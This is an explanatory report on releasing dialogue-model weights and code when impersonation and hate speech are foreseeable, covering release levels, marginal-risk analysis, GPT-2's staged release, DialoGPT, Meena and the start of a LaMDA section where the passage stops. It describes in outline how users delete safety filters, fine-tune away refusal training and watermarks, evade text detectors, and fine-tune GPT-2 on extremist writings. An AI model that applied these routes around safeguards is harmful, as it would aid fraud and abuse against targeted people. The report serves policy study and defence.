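# Releasing the Weights and Code of Dialogue Models When Impersonation and Hate Speech Are Foreseeable

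## What is released, what can go wrong, and how risk is compared with benefit

A dialogue model is a computer program that produces the next turn of a conversation, in text or speech. ChatGPT is a website and app built on one. A developer can keep a model on private servers and let people talk to it over the internet, or publish the files so that anyone can download, run and change it. Universities, volunteer groups and large companies have all published dialogue models. Since about 2019 they have done so knowing that strangers could use the models to impersonate people or to produce hate speech in quantity. In 2019 OpenAI responded to these risks by releasing small versions of its text generator GPT-2 first and larger ones later. Other developers have tried filters, application forms, licence terms and training the model to refuse. None of these developers could recall a file once people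 had copied it.

### The parts of a dialogue model

Training a model means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its example conversations well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. The weights alone only produce probabilities for the next word or word fragment, given the conversation so far. The generation code, or decoder, uses these probabilities to select the next word or fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

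Four other parts matter to a release. The developer used training code and training data to make the weights. A safety filter is a separate classifier that blocks user messages or model replies it classifies as unsafe. A hosted demo is a page or app where the public can talk to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

| Part made public | What outsiders can then do | What the developer gives up |
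|---|---|---|
| Hosted demo | Send messages and receive replies | Little: the developer can still log use, limit it, filter replies, ban an account or switch the model off |
| Generation code | Get replies out of weights they hold, with any settings | The obstacle its absence poses to people who cannot write their own |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Sight of who uses it and for what, and the power to withdraw it |
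| Safety filter | Inspect it, reuse it or leave it out | Secrecy about what it misses |
| Training code | Build a similar model | Control over who can repeat the work |
| Training data | Look for bias, or train a rival | The privacy of people whose conversations it contains |

Publishing the weights has the greatest downside for the developer, partly because it weakens the other safeguards. While a model runs on its developer's server, every message has to pass through the safety filter. Users who run the model on their own computers can delete the few lines of code that make up the filter. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that in 2022 users easily got round the filters against sexual imagery that the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion had added.

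Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is harder to remove because it is stored in the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, can still undo it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. An attacker doesn't need to collect the examples, because the model will write them if prompted in the right way.

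### From closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels. The first is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use, and the second is staged release. The third is hosted access, where users enter prompts on a website and read the replies. The fourth is access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. This allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning, but the developer can still track users and limit how fast they send requests. The fifth is the downloadable model, where users get a copy of the weights. The sixth is the fully open release, which adds the training data, code and documentation.

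Researchers draw the lines between these categories differently. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than a thousand researchers, as fully open. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) place it one step below fully open because its licence forbids some uses. They add that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights but not the training code and data.

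A developer can also restrict any level of access to approved applicants. Solaiman thinks this works tolerably for hosted models, where the developer can revoke access, but poorly for downloads, because researchers share files. Stable Diffusion's maker had planned to begin with hosted access alone, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

The step from API to download matters more than any other because a downloaded model can be copied. A developer can ask Hugging Face or GitHub, the sites where most people look for models and code, to take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. It does not affect the copies people already have, which they can pass on directly. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the example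 of Mistral AI, which published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Copying also makes flaws harder to fix. The operator of a hosted model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but the owner of a downloaded copy has to choose to install the fix, and somebody exploiting the flaw will not.

A developer who delays publishing the weights can therefore still release them later, but cannot reverse a release. Some developers now use the delay deliberately. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then opened wider access, and published the weights last.

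A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the cost of hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, at $200,000 or more, excluding servers. They also note that small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Small models matter most for impersonation and hate speech, since neither small talk nor insults require a frontier model. The need for technical skill does little to prevent misuse either. Solaiman and colleagues warn that easy-to-use interfaces help unskilled misusers as well as beginners, and one competent person can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else.

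### Two misuses and what each one needs

Impersonation here means using a model to pose as a particular person without their consent, or to pass as human. Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex. Laws and research datasets define it differently, so two studies that count hateful replies may be counting different things.

A swindler who wants to get money from a student's parents by impersonating her needs a model, material from the student, an account or telephone number that the parents might trust, and a reply from them. The material could be perhaps a few dozen of her messages, or a recording from which a voice-cloning model can generate new speech in her voice. Someone who wants to drive a religious minority off a social network similarly needs a model, samples of the abuse it should imitate, accounts that the network does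 not block, and readers.

An open-weight release makes the model free, apart from the hardware. It also makes the sample material more useful, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune it on one person's messages or on a hateful forum with nobody watching. A company that serves a model over the internet can mark the output as machine-made, for example with a watermark, but Tse and colleagues explain that someone running an open-weight model locally can leave out the marking or train it away.

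Releasing a model doesn't lower the cost of acquiring accounts or an audience. How much this limits the damage depends on the misuse. Mass abuse and propaganda need to reach many people, and Kapoor and colleagues, commenting on a 2023 cost study of disinformation, argue that maintaining accounts and evading moderators probably costs more than writing the posts. But a fraud against one family needs only one phone call. The hard part was imitating someone convincingly, so a model that can do this removes most of the difficulty for the swindler.

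Impostors can use closed models too. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage them from voting in the primary. According to NTIA, the cloning model was proprietary.

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. It imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), used people's replies to refine its conversation. Within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then composing new ones. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a company spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Microsoft could take Tay offline because it ran on the company's own machines, and it apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). After that, no developer could plausibly call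 hateful output from a public chatbot unforeseeable.

Tay's case combined two problems. A model may offend a user who did not want offensive output, or someone may deliberately use it against other people. In the first situation, the operator wants the safeguards to work and will leave them on, so a good filter helps even after the weights are public. In the second, the operator wants the hateful text and will remove the filter. NTIA makes the same distinction for security flaws, which are easier to prevent when the person deploying the model does not want them. The first problem can also return by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. Emily Dinan and colleagues later proposed an eight-part framework for deciding on the release of conversational models.

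### What release is good for

Reproducibility is the plainest benefit. A scientist who publishes a finding about a hosted model depends on the company to keep that model running, and companies retire models regularly. With the weights on a disk, a colleague can repeat the experiment years later. (Repeating the training is another matter, and takes the data and code as well.)

Independent safety research depends on weights even more. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often requires them. Some research on abuse also needs a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. It had to use models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the replies the researchers wanted to study.

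Privacy is a more everyday benefit of release. A clinic can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' words to another company. It can also add its own protections. NTIA gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose maker writes filters for harmful mental-health advice that a general-purpose developer might never have thought of.

Releasing weights also gives access to people whom the large developers do not serve. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 models at around $6 million, and Bengio and colleagues say that leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Fine-tuning an existing model costs a small fraction of that, so a university in a poor country or a group that wants a chatbot in a minority language can afford it.

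It is harder to say how large these gains are. Kapoor and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to openness, wrote in 2024 that the economic benefits were largely undocumented. One benefit they list is that publishing the weights lets many people, rather than one company, decide what a model may say. This helps a support group that wants frank talk about drugs, but it also helps the owner of a hateful forum.

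### Measuring the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed settling such arguments by assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. Their method has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. To illustrate the method, suppose somebody wants to use a bot to fill the replies under every post by mosques and Muslim charities on a large social network with hateful messages.

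1. *Identify the threat*, including who would carry it out and with what means. Here it is one person with a gaming computer and no budget. He fine-tunes a small open-weight model on posts from a hateful forum, or downloads a copy that someone else has already altered, and connects it to a few hundred accounts.
2. *Describe the existing risk*, as it would be without open models. People write such abuse by hand, and simple scripts can paste it under thousands of posts. State agencies in China and Russia were mass-producing propaganda before they had language models to help.
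3. *Describe the existing defences.* The network sets tests to catch bots, looks for accounts that act in step, removes duplicate posts and runs classifiers over the text. Some countries prosecute the author.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Compared with a pasting script, the model adds variety, which gets past duplicate detection, and it can argue back. Compared with a closed chatbot, it removes the company that might notice and close the account, although people get round those companies' safeguards as well. The figure that matters is how many more hateful replies stay up long enough for their targets to read them. A count of how many the model can write is no substitute.
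5. *Ask how easily defenders can adapt.* A large network can tighten its checks on accounts without knowing which model wrote the text, and can use open models to train better detectors. A small forum with two volunteer moderators has fewer options.
6. *State the assumptions.* This analysis takes it that accounts stay costly to set up and keep. An AI agent that registered and tended them by itself would upset that. It also takes harm to grow with the audience, yet a person who receives forty vile private messages is harmed with no audience at all.

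Under these assumptions, the added risk looks modest on the large network and considerably higher on the small forum. The fourth step is the weak one, as is typical. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven published studies of different misuses and found the analysis incomplete in six. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 study of voice-cloning scams identified the threat clearly but made little direct comparison with closed models or other tools.

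The method does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, since defenders use the same tools and have better access to the systems. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because users had fine-tuned open models to depict specific people, non-experts could then use the resulting models, and there were already victims. The second case closely resembles impersonation, since in both the harm comes from copying a particular person.

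Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It has no way to weigh risk against benefit or to account for the harm of not releasing a model. It covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. It can show that a model developer and a social network should coordinate, but it cannot make them do so.

### The objection from small steps

If developers only have to compare a new model's risk with that of existing models, small increases can accumulate across releases. If each of ten releases raises the volume of abuse on a network by 5 percent, each looks tolerable compared with the one before, but together they raise the volume by 63 percent. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each release against it. The report adds that better defences can keep marginal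 risk low even as models improve.

The remedy is sound, but nobody seems to have applied it to these two misuses. Tse and colleagues observe that no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models exist yet. The red lines they borrow from an earlier framework cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The list omits hate speech, and a fraud against one family would hardly count as large-scale. They do ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be, so the comparison at least does not rest on the latest release alone.

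In a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested by executive order, NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, greater than the risk from other technology or smaller models, and additional to the risk from models already in circulation. The third condition is practical because no rule can recall those models, but it also means that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. NTIA recognized this danger and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

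NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights at that time. The evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the ability to act. Closed models could serve as an early warning, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. NTIA acknowledged that proof that a model is too dangerous to publish may arrive only after somebody has published it. The report also applies poorly to small chatbots and voice models, because its mandate covered models with at least 10 billion parameters, and most open models that could then make political deepfakes were smaller. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

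Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026 with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, make no policy recommendations as such. They accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. They treat marginal risk as one useful approach, though complex in practice, and repeat the warning that small increases in risk add up. They estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, which leaves little time to learn from a closed model's misuse before an open model can be misused in the same way. To avoid catastrophic harm, they say developers should evaluate the risks before releasing weights, and the tests should allow for bad actors who fine-tune the model and remove its protections. In their view, it is still unclear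 who should be responsible for the harm when someone else has altered the model.

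## GPT-2, 2019: release in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a few lines of text in the same style for a page or more. GPT-2 was not a dialogue model, but Microsoft built the dialogue model DialoGPT on its design later that year. OpenAI was cautious partly because GPT-2 could be misused. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses as misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automated abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing.

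OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with code for generating text from it, and withheld the other three and the training data. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Shevlane found in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews, that OpenAI's motives were mixed. Staff had spent months trying the model out, and one senior employee remembered generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport and alarming colleagues with the results. Some people had urged OpenAI to release nothing before the US midterm elections of November 2018. OpenAI also wanted to get researchers used to caution before more powerful models arrived. It was in a hurry because a Google team had just mentioned long, realistic articles as an application of its own work, and OpenAI expected Google to release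 such a model in the usual way.

### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a plan for staged release, which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". OpenAI meant the pauses between releases to give people time to study each model and its effects before the next one came out.

| 2019 | Number of weights | Published with the model | Mean credibility of its news stories, 1–10 |
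|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text; a technical paper | Not in the survey |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts; a model-sharing agreement | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those numbers.)

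Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums, talked to groups that were building similar models, and shared the larger versions with four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the release, the partners' contract barred them from passing the model on. It also required them to report on their work every four weeks and to submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

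### Did people believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch first tested GPT-2's best output. They had the model continue a real New York Times article and picked out good results by hand, as people running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI reported that 72 percent of readers in one group judged the invented articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real Times articles.

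For their October survey, Kreps and McCain did not select stories by hand, because doing so hides how often a model fails. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to a range of 1 to 10.

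The mean score rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million one, and then by only 0.19 to the full model. With 200 readers per model, the last difference was not statistically significant. Still, more readers found the full model's stories wholly convincing, with 19 giving top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Many readers complained that they could not follow the logic. One had read a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author was not human, and readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

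OpenAI wrote in November that the small rise in score from the 774-million-parameter model to the full one made it more inclined to release the full model. Anyone who wanted to mass-produce false news could already download the 774-million model, so the full one seemed to add little. This judgement of marginal risk depends heavily on the size of the steps between releases. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million model to the full one, more than four times the last increase, so if OpenAI had skipped the August release of the 774-million model, the same figures would have looked like a reason to wait.

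The survey has other limits too. Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, starting with the smallest, so the groups of readers may have differed in ways unrelated to the model. All the stories were about one ship. More importantly, finding a news report believable doesn't show that readers would believe a fake message from their daughter. Jack Clark, who then led OpenAI's policy team, later conceded in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI had named impersonation as a danger without running any experiment on it.

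Later models did better than GPT-2 in such tests. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues with 697 people. The participants were slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, than false tweets written by people (scores of 0.89 and 0.92). In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), readers trusted fake news articles equally whether AI or people had written them.

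### Fine-tuning on extremist texts

The Middlebury study dealt more directly with hate speech. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected writings from four extremist ideologies and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. The white-supremacist set consisted of manifestos by mass killers, and the jihadist set consisted of translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set contained a book and 22 issues of a magazine, and the Marxist-Leninist set was mostly older works, including some by Lenin and Mao.

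The researchers gave each copy the same opening words, about the greatest danger facing the world. They fed the last sentence of the output back in as a new prompt, did this three times, and joined the four pieces. They made about 50 such texts per ideology. Since nobody has a good measure of ideology, they used vocabulary as a stand-in. They listed the most distinctive words in each group of texts and had software sort the texts by topic.

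The copies quickly picked up the terms of their sources, and the texts fell into clear clusters. However, one white-supremacist text argued against Christianity for several lines, apparently because the source manifesto had presented that view in order to rebut it. Such errors might matter little in practice. The researchers expected extremists to use a model to flood the comments under videos and posts, where taking the intended side is more important than making sense.

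However, sharing a vocabulary with a manifesto is an easy test to pass. The study did not measure whether the texts would persuade or frighten anyone, and a survey of experts and lay readers was only planned. The study showed that a group needs very little material to make a general model write in the group's idiom. Staged release offered no protection against this by October, because anyone could fine-tune the 774-million-parameter model.

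### Why detection did not settle the matter

Release would be less worrying if social networks could reliably recognise the output. OpenAI's simplest detector used the frequencies of words and word pairs. On a test set of half human and half machine-written texts, where guessing scores 50 percent, it classified 88 percent correctly for the smallest model but only 74 percent for the largest. When the generator had to choose each word from the 40 most likely candidates, those scores rose to 97 and 93 percent. A stronger detector, based on a language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95 percent on text from the largest model.

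OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Suppose a network carries a million posts, a thousand of them written by a model, and its detector misjudges 5 percent of each kind. It would catch 950 of the model's posts but also flag 49,950 posts by people, so about 98 of every 100 flagged posts would have been written by people. With an error rate of 0.01 percent, the detector would wrongly flag only about a hundred posts.

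The 95 percent accuracy was also measured under favourable conditions. The test passages were several hundred words long, and accuracy passed 90 percent only at about 70 words. Many insults are shorter than that. Someone who holds the weights can also choose the generation setting, and Solaiman and colleagues found that some detectors trained on text from one setting did no better than guessing on text from another.

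Fine-tuning also helps people evade detection. The Middlebury team ran its extremist texts through the detector in Grover, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that generates and recognises fake news, and the detector missed most of them. The team still thought it useful because it hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even 1 or 2 percent of the posts from a network of accounts, experts would have grounds for suspicion. That reasoning only works if the rate of false alarms is well below 1 percent, and the team had tested only a small sample.

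People were no more reliable at detection. Untrained readers identified 54 percent of texts correctly, and 72 percent with a tool that highlighted unlikely words. In another experiment, restricting generated text to likely words made it easier for software to detect but harder for people.

OpenAI concluded that platforms should combine detectors with human judgement and with information about accounts, such as how fast they post and how many share the same internet address. It published its best detector in November, accepting that evaders could now test their text against it.

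### The dispute over withholding

The day after the February announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, argued for publishing everything. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, first estimated the cost of reproducing the model. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger. Renting ten servers with eight processors each for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error.

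A foreign government that wanted to swing an election could easily pay that, but many of the people trying to expose its campaign could not. The only practical defence Howard saw was to give everyone affected the same tools, so that they could recognise and answer false material. On this view, OpenAI was keeping the model from the defenders while barely delaying the most dangerous attackers. But Howard also valued the delay. Security researchers normally give people time to prepare before publishing a software flaw, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that habit. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

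By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had hardly used the necessary software before, spent about 200 hours on his copy and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. In June he announced that he would publish it. Clark called him and described how propagandists might use such a model, but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that a custom of respecting other developers' caution could matter a great deal with later systems. Leahy decided not to publish. His model had in any case turned out much weaker than the original.

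Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August. Gokaslan thought a patient team could train one for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and let users request a style, such as that of a conspiracy forum. Other developers cooperated. Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models, and the chip maker NVIDIA published the code but not the weights of a model five times the size of GPT-2. Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a comparable model away from malicious users for four to seven months.

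Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, objected mainly to how OpenAI treated researchers. His team had built its detector by adapting its generator, and he argued that nobody could develop defences against models they could not study. OpenAI had offered the team only limited access, without the weights or the largest version, so the team trained its own model. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2. OpenAI's tight control therefore led to some of the copies that undermined it. Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

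OpenAI replied that release helps attackers as well as defenders, and that people can evade detectors. Shevlane adds that a detector protects nobody until websites pay to run it and readers care about the result. These are persuasive reasons not to publish the weights for everyone, but they do not explain why only four institutions should have had access. The defenders' argument supports giving many more researchers the model under contract, which OpenAI could not do quickly because it negotiated each agreement individually.

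The argument from cost grew stronger with time. Clark put the price of training GPT-2 at around $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, while Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 figure at about $20. Withholding the model could give people months to prepare, but it could not keep the capability scarce.

### What nine quiet months can prove

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been reading public sites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and organised hatred. They found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. Interest had declined by mid-May, and those who talked about misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning.

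This silence could mean that the risk was low, that OpenAI was looking in the wrong places, or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The monitoring had large gaps. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it could not rule out work by governments or skilled criminals, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with language models. A scammer who imitates one person in a private email also has no reason to announce it on a forum. Searching the internet for GPT-2's prose would not have filled these gaps, because detectors performed poorly on short or fine-tuned text. The monitoring was better suited to finding amateurs who planned misuse together in public, and the lack of activity is reasonable evidence that the risk from them was low.

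OpenAI's findings are also good evidence that the model was weak. In February it found that GPT-2 needed a few attempts to produce a good sample, and that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics. In November it still considered it difficult to produce convincing template messages with the model without close human supervision. For many purposes, a spammer would have done better to write one message and copy it many times.

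OpenAI withheld the full model for most of this period. Until May, outsiders had only the smallest version, and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for less than three months when OpenAI made its final decision. The lack of visible misuse was therefore some evidence about the smaller models but little about the full one. Withholding the full model may even have partly caused that lack of misuse, although a full-sized copy from Brown had been available since August without visible widespread abuse.

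Five years later Clark wrote that every misuse on the February list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. He thought OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself when few existed, and that easy-to-use interfaces had therefore done much to spread misuse. His account makes GPT-2's weakness the most likely reason that so little misuse was seen in 2019, which means that year was a poor guide to what more capable models would make possible.

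Developers still stage open-weight releases, but in 2026 Z.AI staged GLM-5.3 by who had access instead of by model size. Its security partners could therefore examine the same model that strangers would later alter, whereas OpenAI had to infer the dangers of a large model partly from how the public used smaller ones.

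## DialoGPT, Meena and LaMDA, 2019–2022: weights without generation code, or no weights

In the winter of 2019–20, Microsoft and Google each announced a chatbot trained on social-media conversations, and both companies worried about offensive replies. Microsoft published the weights of its model, DialoGPT, but left out the generation code. Google published neither for its model, Meena, and did not open a demo. Google also withheld the weights of LaMDA, a much larger model it described in 2022. LaMDA's developers warned that people could use such a system to imitate how a particular person talks, and researchers have since tested how well that works.

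### DialoGPT

*DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft adapted GPT-2 to conversation. The researchers collected 147 million exchanges from Reddit, dated 2005 to 2017, then removed replies containing phrases from a large blocklist and left out many forums that were likely to be offensive. They trained models with 117, 345 and 762 million weights, some of them starting from GPT-2's weights. Microsoft's download page for the middle size, *DialoGPT-medium*, lists the MIT licence, which does not restrict what people use the model for.

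Judges compared single replies by the middle model with single replies by real Reddit users. They picked the person's reply as more human-like in 50 percent of comparisons and the model's in 45 percent.

Anyone who downloads DialoGPT still needs generation code to get a reply, because the weights give only next-word probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these:

p(reply | conversation) = p(word 1 | conversation) × p(word 2 | conversation, word 1) × …

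The generation code has to turn these probabilities into a choice. Suppose a user asks whether money buys happiness, and the weights give "Depends" a probability of 0.40, "No" 0.25 and "Yes" 0.15, with thousands of other words sharing the remaining 0.20. The simplest code always takes the likeliest word. Another method, top-K sampling, keeps only the K likeliest words and draws one at random. With K set to 3, the code discards everything except these three words, rescales their probabilities to 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, and draws. It does the same for each later word until it draws a marker that ends the reply. (DialoGPT's reply in one published sample was "Depends how much money you spend on it.")

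Better generation code gives better replies. In their most successful version, Zhang and colleagues generated 16 candidate replies and ranked them using a second model, trained to predict the question from the reply. A bland reply such as "I don't know" gets a low score because it could follow almost any question and so makes no particular one likely. With this ranking, judges found the model's reply more human-like than the person's in 50 percent of comparisons and less human-like in 46 percent.

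### A barrier ten lines high

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they could not release DialoGPT's generation code because the model occasionally produced toxic output. They offered an invitation-only demo with toxicity controls. Anyone else had to write the code or find it elsewhere.

Code for generating text with DialoGPT was easy to find, because the model has the same architecture as GPT-2 and OpenAI had published generation code for GPT-2 in February 2019. The project's web page (Microsoft, *DialoGPT*, 2019) links to several outside decoders, including a ten-line script from the Hugging Face team. Microsoft began listing such decoders on its GitHub page on 6 January 2020, about two months after the release. The list later included a bot for the messaging service Telegram, a tutorial on fine-tuning DialoGPT into a custom chatbot, and a version of the re-ranking method. Microsoft had published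 the reverse model that re-ranking needs, so outsiders could also reproduce Microsoft's best results.

Withholding the code could only stop people who could download and run a large neural network but could not copy ten lines of Python, and there can't have been many of them. Microsoft later gave up the barrier in practice. Its Azure catalogue now includes working chat code for the largest model, although on GitHub Microsoft still describes its own script as available by invitation. Hugging Face's *DialoGPT large* page, which includes a similar script, recorded about 2,000 downloads in a month in the summer of 2026.

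Leaving out the generation code may even have made ordinary use less safe. Microsoft was working on a decoder to steer the model away from toxic replies, but did not release it. Hobbyists who wanted a polite chatbot therefore had to use someone else's code, without Microsoft's controls. The omission did not hinder people who wanted abusive replies, because they would have removed the controls anyway. Microsoft also stated that it was not responsible for what third parties generated and that offensive output did not reflect its views. Leaving out the code served to distance Microsoft from abuse better than to prevent it, because the company could truthfully say that it had not supplied the program that produced the words.

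Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft warned that DialoGPT might reproduce biases in its data and agree with unethical or offensive statements. Such agreement is hard to filter, because "I agree with you" contains no offensive word. They said a major motive for releasing the weights was to let other researchers study these problems and find remedies.

In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues ran DialoGPT and Facebook's BlenderBot through their own safety tests. They also cite a 2021 study by Sheng and colleagues, who gave both models various personas and measured how the choice of persona changed the harm in their replies. This work was possible because the barrier to using the weights was low. If Microsoft had made them hard to use, it would have shut out many of the people it hoped would study them.

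### Meena

Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes a model with 2.6 billion weights, trained on 341 gigabytes of text from public social-media conversations. To evaluate it, crowd workers held about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots and recorded whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible but unspecific reply to someone who says they love tennis.

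The two percentages averaged 79 for Meena and 86 for people. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* puts Mitsuku, which had won a well-known annual chatbot prize four years running, at 56. DialoGPT and the other existing chatbots in the comparison scored no higher. DialoGPT had looked nearly human when judges saw one reply at a time, so a whole conversation seems to have been a much harder test. This is one reason to think the published model was of little use to an impostor in 2020.

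Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing a research demo of Meena because of safety and bias challenges. Google was still weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights, and might do so "in the coming months". In July 2021 Dinan and colleagues reported that Google had not published them, which made Meena's experiments hard to reproduce.

Besides the chatbot itself, Google's main result was that perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, closely tracked human ratings. Across eight versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in ratings. If this is right, developers can compare chatbots with a quick calculation instead of paying people to talk to them. Without the weights, another laboratory could not check the calculation on those eight versions and would have had to train its own.

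Outsiders could not check Google's reason for withholding the model either, because Adiwardana and Luong had measured only whether replies were sensible and specific, and did not report how often Meena was offensive. MIT Technology Review called the delay "probably a good thing", citing Microsoft's experience with Tay.

There were options between Google's choice and Microsoft's. Dinan and colleagues considered two hypothetical teams, one that wants to publish a dialogue model's weights and one that wants to open a small demo. They suggested that the first team might send the weights only to researchers who applied, though it would have to read the applications. The second could put the demo behind a password, cap the number of users and cut off abusers. Either arrangement would have let outsiders measure Meena's faults.

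Withholding Meena prevented outsiders from misusing it but did much less to keep similar models out of circulation, because Facebook published a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters later in 2020.

### LaMDA and the warning about impersonation

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model with up to 137 billion weights, about fifty times as many as Meena. The researchers trained it further on human ratings and added a classifier that removed candidate replies it labeled unsafe. Near the end, the paper discusses two dangers that such a classifier does not address.

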